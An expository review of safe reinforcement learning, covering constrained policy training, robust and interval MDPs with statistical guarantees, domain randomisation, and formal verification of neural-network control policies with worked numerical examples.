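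A one-step example from the same paper shows why. One action has no cost and always fails, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25 per cent, the lowest-cost policy chooses the failing action half the time. Schmid and colleagues instead count costs only in successful runs, so failing on purpose does not lower the cost. With this change, their delivery robot used 19.7 units of energy per successful trip instead of 21.8. The standard objective may be acceptable when failure means that an agent follows a particle slightly too closely, but not when it means that a robot falls off a ramp, because the objective rewards deliberate failure.

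### What the comparison with a plain estimate shows

Belzner and Wirsing also tested a version of their algorithm that ignores confidence. It sets the weight on return to max(0, *s* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *s* is the observed share of episodes that satisfy the constraint. Over 12 repeats of Particle Dance with one permitted close approach, this version satisfied the constraint more often than required and earned lower returns.

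They credit the Bayesian treatment for the difference, but the shapes of the two formulas could explain it equally well. Suppose 85 per cent of episodes must be safe, and 87 per cent of 10,000 have been. The confidence and the Bayesian weight on return are then both almost 1, whereas the plain formula gives a weight of 0.02/0.15 = 0.13. The plain formula gives full weight to return only if every episode is safe, so it pushes the policy towards more safety than required. A plain estimate with a steeper formula might do as well as the Bayesian one. The two versions may also have used different data, because the printed formula for the plain estimate divides by the 20 episodes of a single round.

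Pooling the totals is a more serious weakness. If early policies satisfy φ in 95 per cent of 10,000 episodes, that is 1,000 more passes than the required 85 per cent. Later policies could then satisfy it in only 80 per cent of the next 20,000 episodes before the pooled rate fell to 85 per cent. This could happen in Particle Dance, where the untrained policy is already likely to meet the constraint. In Obstacle Run the error went the other way. Early failures stayed in the totals, so the confidence during training lagged behind the separate verification results. Belzner and Wirsing warn that estimates made during training need care for this reason. Verification of the finished policy is unaffected because it starts its counts from zero.

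The paper acknowledges other limits besides the restriction to episodes of bounded length. The algorithm does not keep the agent safe while it learns, and the paper gives no proof that it converges. The method also has no rule for when to stop improving the return, although a minimum return could be added as a further constraint.

### Verifying an abstract model first

Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, verify before they train, the reverse of PSyCo's order. Their method needs some advance knowledge of the task. The team first builds a small abstract MDP that keeps only what the requirements depend on. For a task set in a building, for example, each room becomes one location, and the abstract actions are moves between rooms. A program then proposes abstract policies, a probabilistic model checker computes whether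 each satisfies the PCTL requirements, and the user picks one from those with the best trade-offs. Finally, an agent learns the details by ordinary reinforcement learning, but without any action that contradicts the chosen abstract policy, so if that policy never enters room A, the agent cannot step through its door.

In the first case study, an agent collects flags in a building where cameras watch some doorways, and detection ends the mission. The agent must reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. The abstract MDP had 448 states, compared with 14,976 in the full task, but still allowed about 4 × 10⁹⁹ abstract policies. Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 of these at random, found 14 that met both requirements, and trained agents with three of them.

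| Training | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| Abstract policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| Abstract policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| Abstract policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

All three restricted agents matched the values the model checker had computed. The agent with policy C was safer and earned more reward than the unrestricted agent, which never found as good a solution even in runs of more than a billion episodes. Apart from any guarantee, restricting the search evidently helped the agent find a better solution here.

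The second case study simulates a system that uses prompts to guide a person with dementia through washing their hands and calls a caregiver if the prompts fail. The probability of a call had to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, so that the person saw the caregiver regularly but not too often. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning almost never called (with probability 0.0004), while the restricted agents called with probabilities of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18. This time the restriction slowed learning, which took a hundred million episodes instead of a million, because the abstract policies often withheld prompts and left the agent few chances to try different voices.

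The guarantee depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy within the restrictions. The abstract model of the building assumes that the agent will learn to cross the least visible part of each doorway, where the detection rate is 5 to 7 per cent. Policy C's figure of 0.78 is consistent with two crossings at 5 per cent and two at 7 per cent. In full view of the cameras the rates are three times as high, and the same four crossings would succeed only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that has not yet learned where to cross can therefore violate the requirement while following the abstract policy. Mason and colleagues say that suboptimal policies may not satisfy the requirements, which conflicts with their claim that the agent can explore without violating them. In the hand-washing study, they attribute a small deviation, 0.18 instead of the verified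 0.17, to incomplete learning.

The other assumption is that the abstract model is accurate. If a camera is better than its specification, the model checker's result is correct for the model but may not hold for the real building. Mason and colleagues left repairing inaccurate models to future work. PSyCo needs no such model, but its evidence comes only from test runs. The two approaches are easy to combine, since a team can also test the policy produced by restricted training. Mason and colleagues did this with 10,000 runs for each policy.

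### Whether the constraints hold after training

Finished policies often break the limits they were trained to respect. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained policies with five standard algorithms for constrained MDPs and then ran each policy for 100 new episodes. The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and the limit on average cost per episode was 25. On PointGoal1, where a robot steers to a goal among hazards, three of the algorithms produced policies with high returns but average costs of 47 to 52. A fourth, CPO, stayed within the limit with an average cost of 19, but its return was about a ninth of theirs.

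They also calculated the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. If this tail average is within the limit, at least 90 per cent of episodes are too, so it is a sufficient test for a requirement with *p* = 0.9. No policy passed this test in the first comparison, which covered three navigation tasks. The tail averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. CPO had a tail average cost of 139 on PointGoal1, although its mean cost was acceptable.

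Stronger constraints did not help on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including some that penalised the tail directly, and returns collapsed before the tail came within the limit. On four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the tail within the limit and still earned good returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the tail depends on how often episodes are both safe and well rewarded. This fits the contrast between Particle Dance and Obstacle Run, but the methods succeeded only on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Each tail average is also based on only ten episodes per policy.

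Lu and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee from the mixture to the deployed policy. Their augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which damps the oscillation. They prove that the final policy comes close to satisfying the constraints, but only for policies much simpler than neural networks. In tests with neural networks on three of the running tasks, one version of their method and PPO-Lag, the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO, both stayed within the limit on average in every task. On HalfCheetah, CPO exceeded the limit by 6 on average but by 69 in its worst training run, which shows that an average over training runs can hide a bad policy.

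The two studies report very different costs for PPO-Lag on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues measured an average cost about 8 below the limit of 25, while Tetteh and Fleming measured 548. Lu and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps and searched for good settings, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Knowing which algorithm trained a policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy meets a constraint.

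Mestres and colleagues aim to control the cost throughout training as well as at the end. Each update follows the direction that most improves return as closely as possible while keeping the estimated cost near or below its limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. Neural networks would need an impractical number of episodes. For 100,000 parameters, gradient terms of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of one in a million per update, their formula requires more than 500 million episodes for every update.

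Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used far less data and did not meet all the conditions of the proof. The policies still broke the safety conditions much less often than policies from ordinary training, and they worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. On a squatting task, ordinary training with a well-chosen fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as the new method. But the right penalty varied from task to task, and Mestres and colleagues know of no clear way to choose it in advance.

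## Robustness when the model of the environment is wrong

### The gap between simulator and deployment

Mestres and colleagues moved their policies from a simulator to a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, but policies often do worse after such a move. A simulator never matches the world exactly in friction, mass, lighting or delays. The common name for this mismatch is the sim-to-real gap (*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, 2025). Running more simulated episodes does not close the gap. For example, the delivery robot's designers would learn nothing about rain from more simulated crossings of a dry ramp.

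A team can deal with errors in its model of the environment by stating how wrong the model might be and planning for the worst case within that range. This guarantees a minimum level of expected performance as long as the real environment falls within the range. The team can also train the policy in many different simulators, which works for much larger problems but guarantees little.

### Planning for the worst case

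A robust MDP replaces the fixed transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP with a set of possible ones, called an uncertainty set. When the agent picks an action *a* in state *s*, an imaginary adversary called nature picks the probabilities in the uncertainty set U(s, a) that are worst for the agent. The next state *s′* is then drawn from those probabilities. The set covers errors in the model of how the environment responds, but not sensor errors.

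The value V(s) of a state is the best return that the agent can guarantee from there on. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes that are also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the equation that these values satisfy, the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over *a* of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states *s′*

Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for MDPs. A program solves the robust equation by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The robust policy takes the maximizing action in every state. For a requirement such as "reach the door with probability at least 0.9", the equation has no rewards or γ, V is 1 at the door, and V elsewhere is the worst-case probability of reaching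 it.

Suppose a robot has one attempt at a task. Action A has an estimated success probability of 0.95, but the true value could be as low as 0.80. Action B has an estimate of 0.90 and a true value of at least 0.88. Ordinary planning picks A because its estimate is higher, while robust planning picks B because its worst case is better. Choosing B lowers the probability of success by 5 percentage points if the estimates are right, and raises it by 8 if both true values are as low as they could be.

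With more than two outcomes, the program has to find the worst list of probabilities. This is easy in an interval MDP, where each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a crossing can end in a delivery (value 1, probability 0.70 to 0.90), a robot stuck halfway (value 0.5, probability 0.05 to 0.25) or a fall (value 0, probability 0.02 to 0.10). In the method Suilen and colleagues describe, the program first gives each outcome its lower limit, which uses 0.77 of the total probability, and then assigns the remaining 0.23 starting with the worst outcome. The fall gets 0.08 more and reaches its upper limit. The other 0.15 goes to getting stuck, which rises to 0.20, and the delivery stays at 0.70. The worst-case value is therefore 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.80.

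An action that appears safer can be less robust to model error if it takes more steps. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can move fast and reach the goal directly with an estimated probability of 0.78, or choose a medium speed, which is safer per move but needs two moves. Both speeds meet the requirement if every probability may be off by 0.05, but only the fast one does if the margin is 0.1, because the error can reduce the chance of success on both medium moves. The paper's method returns every action that it can permit together with the others, rather than a single policy, so it could also be used to filter a learned policy's actions.

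### Why uncertainty has to be independent across states

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately in each state, so it can combine conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose a robot crosses an open yard and later returns the same way. Each crossing succeeds with probability 0.99 in a tailwind and 0.90 in a headwind. In a steady wind, the robot has a tailwind one way and a headwind the other, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89. The equation assumes a headwind both ways, which gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. This is a valid lower bound, but the probability would be that low only if the wind reversed between the two crossings.

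An uncertainty set is called rectangular if nature's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity is essentially the weakest condition under which the equation gives the exact answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors. Without it, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast on every such problem. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that dependencies between states arise naturally when transition probabilities share parameters, just as both crossings depend on the same wind.

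It also matters whether nature can choose separately for each action. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 point and the other to a state worth nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. After each visit it returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return depends on what nature is allowed to do:

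| Nature chooses | Guaranteed return | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The result of each action separately, at every visit | 0 | None helps, since both actions may lead to the worthless state |
| Which action is the good one, afresh at every visit | 2.37 | Pick an action at random every time |
| Which action is the good one, once and for all | 4.29 | Pick at random once, then remember which action paid |

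Many standard methods use the assumption in the first row. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops faster methods for the assumption in the second row, which is less cautious but may require the agent to choose at random. Grand-Clément notes that random choices can be hard to explain to the people who carry them out, for example when the actions are medical treatments. The third row describes the situation most accurately, but the policy needs a memory and can't be found using the robust Bellman equation.

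### Setting the intervals from data

Records of real transitions can supply the intervals. If an action succeeded in a fraction p̂ of *n* independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality places its true probability of success within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of p̂, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 trials and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this half-width is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043.

By this formula, the margin of 0.15 for action A corresponds to about 82 tries and the margin of 0.02 for action B to about 4,600. Robust planning therefore selects B mainly because the team has tried it more often. If A still succeeds 95 per cent of the time after 1,000 tries, its lower limit rises to 0.907 and robust planning switches to A. The lower limit also depends on the formula used. For 950 successes in 1,000 tries, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower limit of about 0.935 because, unlike Hoeffding's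 inequality, it accounts for the smaller variation between samples when success rates are near 0 or 1.

### From many intervals to one guarantee

A model with 10,000 unknown transition probabilities needs 10,000 intervals. If each has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value, about 500 of them could be wrong. The Bonferroni correction, which is also used for repeated tests, divides the allowed 5 per cent among the intervals. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may then miss with a probability of only 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. With 1,000 tries per interval, the correction increases the half-width from 0.043 to 0.080, but only about 3,500 tries are needed to bring it back to 0.043.

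If all the intervals contain the true values, the real environment belongs to the uncertainty set, so the policy's real value is at least its worst-case value over the set. This bound holds with 95 per cent confidence. Results of this form are called probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees.

The guarantee covers every policy at once because the intervals describe the environment, not a particular policy. A team can therefore compare thousands of policies on the same data without the correction for repeated testing that it would need if it ran each one. But the data must come from the real environment, since intervals fitted to simulated transitions describe only the simulator, and the environment must not change after the data is collected.

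Collecting enough data is the main difficulty, because the team needs thousands of trials of every relevant action in every relevant state, including states the robot seldom visits. The gap between the estimated success rate and its lower limit also grows over an episode. If each of ten steps has an estimated success rate of 0.99 and a lower limit of 0.95, the estimated probability that all ten succeed is 0.90, but the guaranteed probability is only 0.60.

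### Sharing data between states

Two recent methods learn more from the same data by using prior knowledge of the environment's structure. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) expresses transition probabilities as formulas that share a few unknown parameters. In its main example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message gets through at a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

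The method first learns an interval for each distinct formula, as before. If the interval at one position is 0.6 to 0.8, then v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ must lie between 0.6 and 0.8 there. Every position adds such a constraint, and only some pairs of θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy them all. The program uses these pairs to calculate narrower intervals for every formula, including formulas for positions the rover has never visited. The result is again an interval MDP, which the standard method can solve.

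Schnitzer and colleagues compared this with ordinary intervals on the same 100,000 simulated trajectories, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The ordinary method already pooled the data for transitions with identical formulas. The table gives the lower and upper limits each method could establish for the policy that is best in the true model.

| Test problem | States | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
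|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, probability of success | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, probability of success | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game, expected reward | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement, expected reward | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

For the rover, the ordinary method gave no guarantee about a policy that succeeds about half the time. The new method gave a much stronger guarantee and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gain is large because this version of the problem has about a million transitions but only six unknown parameters. A still tighter variant of the method did not finish within two hours on any of the rover problems, and the version in the table timed out on a betting problem with 185,209 different formulas.

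These guarantees depend on the formulas being right. They were right in the tests because the simulated data came from models of exactly the assumed form. A real channel might also fade in dust storms, which the formula leaves out. The method can sometimes detect such an error. If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, either the formulas are wrong or an event with a probability of at most one in a thousand has occurred. But a wrong formula can still fit all the intervals, in which case the team gets no warning.

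The same three researchers use a different kind of structure in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025). A factored MDP describes each state by several components that change independently, given the current state and action. In one example network, each computer's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. Ten computers can be in 1,024 joint states, so an ordinary model has about a million transition probabilities for each action. If each computer has two neighbours, a factored model needs only eight failure probabilities per computer, or 80 in all.

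The difficult step is recombining the components. Suppose two computers work with probabilities *p* between 0.2 and 0.6 and *q* between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that both work, *pq*, is at most 0.18, reached only when *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, and the chance that only the first works is then 0.42. If a program multiplies the limits separately for each outcome, the results allow 0.18 to be paired with a chance of 0.14 that only the first works, which no *p* and *q* could produce. Schnitzer and colleagues rule out many of these impossible pairs by adding linear constraints known as McCormick envelopes. On an aircraft problem, multiplying the limits gave a guaranteed success probability of 0.65. The new constraints gave 0.73, the same as an exact calculation, in 44 seconds instead of 42 minutes.

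The reduction in data was larger. On the aircraft learning problem, an ordinary model needed a million trajectories to reach a given guarantee at 99.99 per cent confidence. The factored model needed 100,000 with separately multiplied limits and 60,000 with the new constraints. However, the factored model's guarantee no longer holds if two components fail together, for example because they share a power supply.

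### Training in many simulators

Robust planning works through a list of states, and the largest problem in these two papers has about 1.7 million of them. A robot that steers by camera can receive far more distinct images than that. Developers of such robots mostly use domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new simulator settings from chosen ranges, and the policy learns to do well on average across them. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies features such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction.

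The method has worked on difficult tasks. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes how, in 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector using only synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. Later work trained a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn objects in its fingers. OpenAI then widened the ranges of randomization automatically as the policy improved, and extended the work to manipulating a physical Rubik's Cube.

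The same idea applies to language-model agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) replaces sensor noise with noisy text, mechanical faults with temporary errors from online services, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools. It then trains agents on examples that contain these disturbances.

Domain randomisation still maximises an average, so it can favour a policy that does badly in some simulators. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.80 in a tenth of the simulators and 0.967 in the rest. Its average is 0.95, which is higher than action B's, so training favours A, as ordinary planning does. EPOpt, a method the review also covers, maximises the average over only the worst simulators in the collection. Over the worst tenth, A averages 0.80 and B at least 0.88, so EPOpt would choose B.

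Robust adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the random draws with a second policy, which learns to push the robot off balance while the first learns to withstand the pushes. The second policy represents natural forces such as wind or friction, not a deliberate attacker. Unlike nature in a robust MDP, it may fail to find the worst push.

Results from training and testing in simulators give only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case success rate. If a robot's lowest success rate in any simulator the team has tried is 93 per cent, its rate in the worst simulator within the chosen parameter ranges is at most 93 per cent and could be much lower. Robust planning gives a lower bound on the true success rate, provided that the set of environments it considers includes the real one.

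Some theoretical results support randomisation, but only in restricted settings. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists a bound on the sim-to-real gap for uniform randomisation, a result on how much data the method needs for linear systems, and a proof that a randomisation distribution fitted to real data becomes accurate as the data grow. It also describes broad randomisation as a way to make the real world fall within the range of the training simulators, which a developer cannot check in the simulator. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that the bounds on the gap known to its authors all assume finitely many actions, or something stricter, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

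### The cost of caution

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it is too cautious. It assumes the worst value in every interval at once, although the true values are unlikely to all be that bad. The rover's guaranteed success rate of zero shows that this can make the answer useless. Excess caution can also keep a robot in the depot if every route looks too dangerous in the worst case.

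The sets are often larger than the guarantee requires. Grand-Clément shows that the policy achieves its guaranteed value with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. The policy may still achieve that value when the true model lies outside the set, for instance when an interval is wrong only for a state that the policy never visits. A set with 95 per cent confidence can therefore produce a policy that achieves its guaranteed value with a probability above 95 per cent.

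One option is to shrink the set of possible models by collecting more data, but halving the width of an interval takes four times as many samples. Shared parameters and factored models need fewer samples, but the guarantee then depends on assumptions about structure. A team can check whether more data could help before collecting it. Suilen and colleagues describe an optimistic version of the calculation, which uses the values in the set that are best for the agent instead of the worst. If a policy misses its requirement even then, and the set contains the true model, more data will not help. If it passes in the best case and fails in the worst, more data could show whether it meets the requirement.

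Another approach is to consider how likely each model is. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose chance of crashing depends on the weather. Planning for the worst possible storm might keep it on the ground all year. With historical weather records, the operator can instead ask for a policy that is safe enough on at least 99 per cent of days. If the operator knows the weather before take-off, the policy can be different for each day, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Otherwise, the operator has to use the same policy every day.

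The operator can check such a requirement by sampling. Suppose the operator fixes the policy, draws 459 days independently from the distribution of weather, and calculates that the drone is safe enough on all of them. The operator can then claim with 99 per cent confidence that the drone is safe enough on at least 99 per cent of days, since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) uses the same formula to identify states that make a later failure more likely in models with uncertain parameters.

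This gives up protection on the remaining 1 per cent of days, three or four a year, which may include the worst storms. It also requires the weather records to represent the days when the drone will fly. A distribution is harder to estimate than an interval because it has to give each value the right weight, not just include the true value, and a few years of records contain little information about rare storms. An operator who can ground the drone in a storm loses little by planning this way. For a drone that has to fly in any weather, such as one carrying medicines to an island, it is safer to plan for the worst case within a carefully chosen set.

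## Proving properties of neural-network policies

Robust planning produces a policy with a guarantee, but only for problems whose states a program can list. Most neural-network policies have no such guarantee. A proof about such a policy covers every case within stated limits, including cases that tests would miss.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts proofs partly by how many steps they cover. A proof about one decision shows that the policy avoids a forbidden action for all observations in some region, and requires only the network. A proof about whole episodes also requires a model of the environment. Tools for single decisions are much more mature, and only three of the approaches the survey compares cover more than one step.

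### Bounding one decision

Suppose a robot uses a network to compute a score for "go" and a score for "wait" from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂. If the network has no hidden layers, the go score minus the wait score is a linear function of the readings, say 1.5x₁ − 2x₂, and the robot goes when this difference is positive. At the point (1, 0.5) the difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If each reading can be off by up to ε, the worst case lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the difference by 3.5ε. The robot therefore still goes for all of the infinitely many readings in which each input shifts by less than 0.5/3.5 = 1/7.

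Hidden layers make the difference nonlinear. The most common hidden neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It is linear if its input keeps the same sign for all allowed readings. If its input can range from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u, the verifier bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (ℓ, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1.

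Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how a leading verifier combines these lines. It works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each neuron with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the score difference, it uses the lower line where the neuron has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the readings that never exceeds the true difference, and the verifier minimizes it as in the two-sensor case.

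The lines introduce errors. For example, suppose a very small network computes the score difference 0.4 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) from one reading x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.4, because ReLU(2x) is never smaller than ReLU(x).

| Method | Reasoning | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | ReLU(2x) is at least 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1 | −0.6 |
| Straight lines | ReLU(2x) ≥ x/2 and ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 | −0.1 |
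| Straight lines after splitting the range at x = 0 | Both neurons are linear on each half | 0.4 |

The lines give tighter bounds than separate ranges because they preserve both neurons' dependence on the same x. But a lower bound of −0.1 still doesn't prove the property, and in deeper networks a loose range for one neuron leads to looser lines for the neurons after it. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits every unproved region and bounds the parts separately. Li and colleagues' verifier can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially, so some runs will end without an answer.

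Developers who want to repair a policy may need to know everywhere it fails, which is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report that, on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, while a method that allows small errors covered 90.5 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds.

### Why safe decisions do not add up to a safe episode

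Proving that a policy is stable, meaning that sensor errors don't change its decisions, doesn't prove that those decisions are correct. A policy that always drives straight ahead is stable, but it hits the wall at the first bend. Even a proof that decisions are correct may not be enough, because such proofs usually cover only small regions around chosen states. Suppose developers prove that a robot steers correctly within 2 centimetres of its planned path. If each move can add 1 centimetre of drift, the robot may be outside the proven region after three moves.

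An episode can also be safe without stable decisions. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar can pass it safely on the left or the right, even though a tiny sensor error may change which side it chooses.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, found a similar mismatch between correct decisions and successful episodes. Two language models wrote the weights of small policy networks without reinforcement learning, and a model checker calculated how well each policy did. All 18 policies for three tasks achieved the best possible probability as first written, although one language model's networks chose a non-optimal action in about 1 per cent of the states in the data. In another test, the policy had to keep a fuel reserve. Correcting one network state by state raised its share of optimal decisions to 98.4 per cent but made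 it violate this requirement, and a round of feedback from the model checker fixed the violation. Wrong decisions are harmless in states that the policy never visits, but even a few can ruin an episode if they occur in states that it always passes through.

### Computing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through time. The team supplies the equations of motion, the network, a set of starting states, limits on disturbances and the set of unsafe states. The program computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, and repeats this from the new set for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every episode from the starting set is safe up to the last step. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program must show that one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal.

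The sets are usually larger than necessary. A box drawn around a tilted shape also contains corners that the system cannot reach, and the next step has to start from those corners too. The excess tends to grow with the number of steps, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that it was often severe in early methods. A set that contains some unsafe states therefore does not show that the policy is unsafe. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the excess by combining the forward calculation with one that runs backwards in time.

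In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extended bound propagation from the network to the equations of motion. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems using one desktop computer. Four of the properties were false, and CLIPPER proved six of the other eight.

In one of the six, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons had to keep a safe distance for five seconds while the car ahead braked. CLIPPER proved this in half a second, and the four other tools that succeeded took between 10 and 111 seconds. The property is easy to satisfy, though. Under the same equations, a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after the five seconds, and the required distance is about 52 metres.

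None of the tools proved that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target height. They also failed on a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. Training also affects how long verification takes. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 106 seconds to verify one of the same size that was trained to withstand disturbances.

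Policies that use camera images are harder to verify. Earlier researchers divided the possible distances and speeds of an emergency-braking car into 10,000 cells, and could neither prove safety nor find a crash in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undecided.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A certificate makes it possible to prove a property for all future steps by checking a single step. Suppose that at each step a robot's policy reduces its distance from the centre of a corridor to 0.8 times its previous value, while bumps push it sideways by up to 5 centimetres. If the robot is within 25 centimetres of the centre, its distance after the next step is at most 0.8 × 25 + 5 = 25 centimetres. A robot that starts within 25 centimetres of the centre therefore always stays within that distance.

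More complicated systems need a function to describe the safe region. A barrier function h is zero at the edge of the region and positive inside it. If the rate at which h falls never exceeds a fixed multiple of h, the system slows as it approaches the edge and cannot cross it. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion κ at every step, the system approaches the target.

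The team supplies the equations of motion, the policy and a candidate function V, which is often a second neural network. The verifier then checks an inequality such as V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) for all states in a box. This isn't enough, because the system might leave the box, and the verifier hasn't checked the inequality outside it. Li and colleagues therefore consider only states in the box where V is below some threshold, and also require the next state to be in the box. V is then below the threshold at the next state too, so the same argument applies at every later step.

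The main difficulty is finding a suitable function. If the verifier rejects a candidate, the policy may still be safe, and another function may prove it. Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates shift the work of verification to the certificate, which is itself a network whose properties must be proved. The guarantee also requires a limit on the size of disturbances. If the bumps in the corridor followed a normal distribution, one would eventually be large enough to push the robot out of its band.

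A control barrier function shows that a safe action exists in every state of the region, but not that the policy will choose it. Another component has to enforce that choice during operation.

### Turning the policy and its environment into a Markov chain

If the environment is a finite MDP, a model checker can calculate the probability that a policy meets its requirement. Under a fixed policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which contains only states and transition probabilities. The tool COOL-MC builds this chain by querying the network for its action in the starting state, adding every possible next state with its probability, and repeating this for each new state. The model checker Storm then solves a set of equations in which each state's failure probability is the weighted average of the failure probabilities of the states that can follow it. The result has no sampling error, unlike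 an estimate from test runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm.

The bridge-maintenance study *COOL-MC* (2026) applied this to a policy that chooses yearly repairs for three bridges on a shared budget. The full MDP has 156,579 states, but the policy can reach only 27,856 of them. The calculated probability that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55 per cent.

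| Task | Hidden layers | State variables | Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 neurons | 6 | Safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved | 0.5 seconds |
| Steering a simple car | 1 × 500 neurons | 4 | Reaches its goal within 10 seconds | Proved | 79 seconds |
| Bridge maintenance | 4 × 512 neurons | 7 | No bridge fails within 20 years | Probability 0.9645 | 51 seconds |

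The bridge network is by far the largest of the three, but this method only has to run the network once in each state, without analysing its neurons. The method is limited instead by the number of reachable states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes how this number grows very rapidly as models get larger, which also rules out calculating the best policy exactly. The method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

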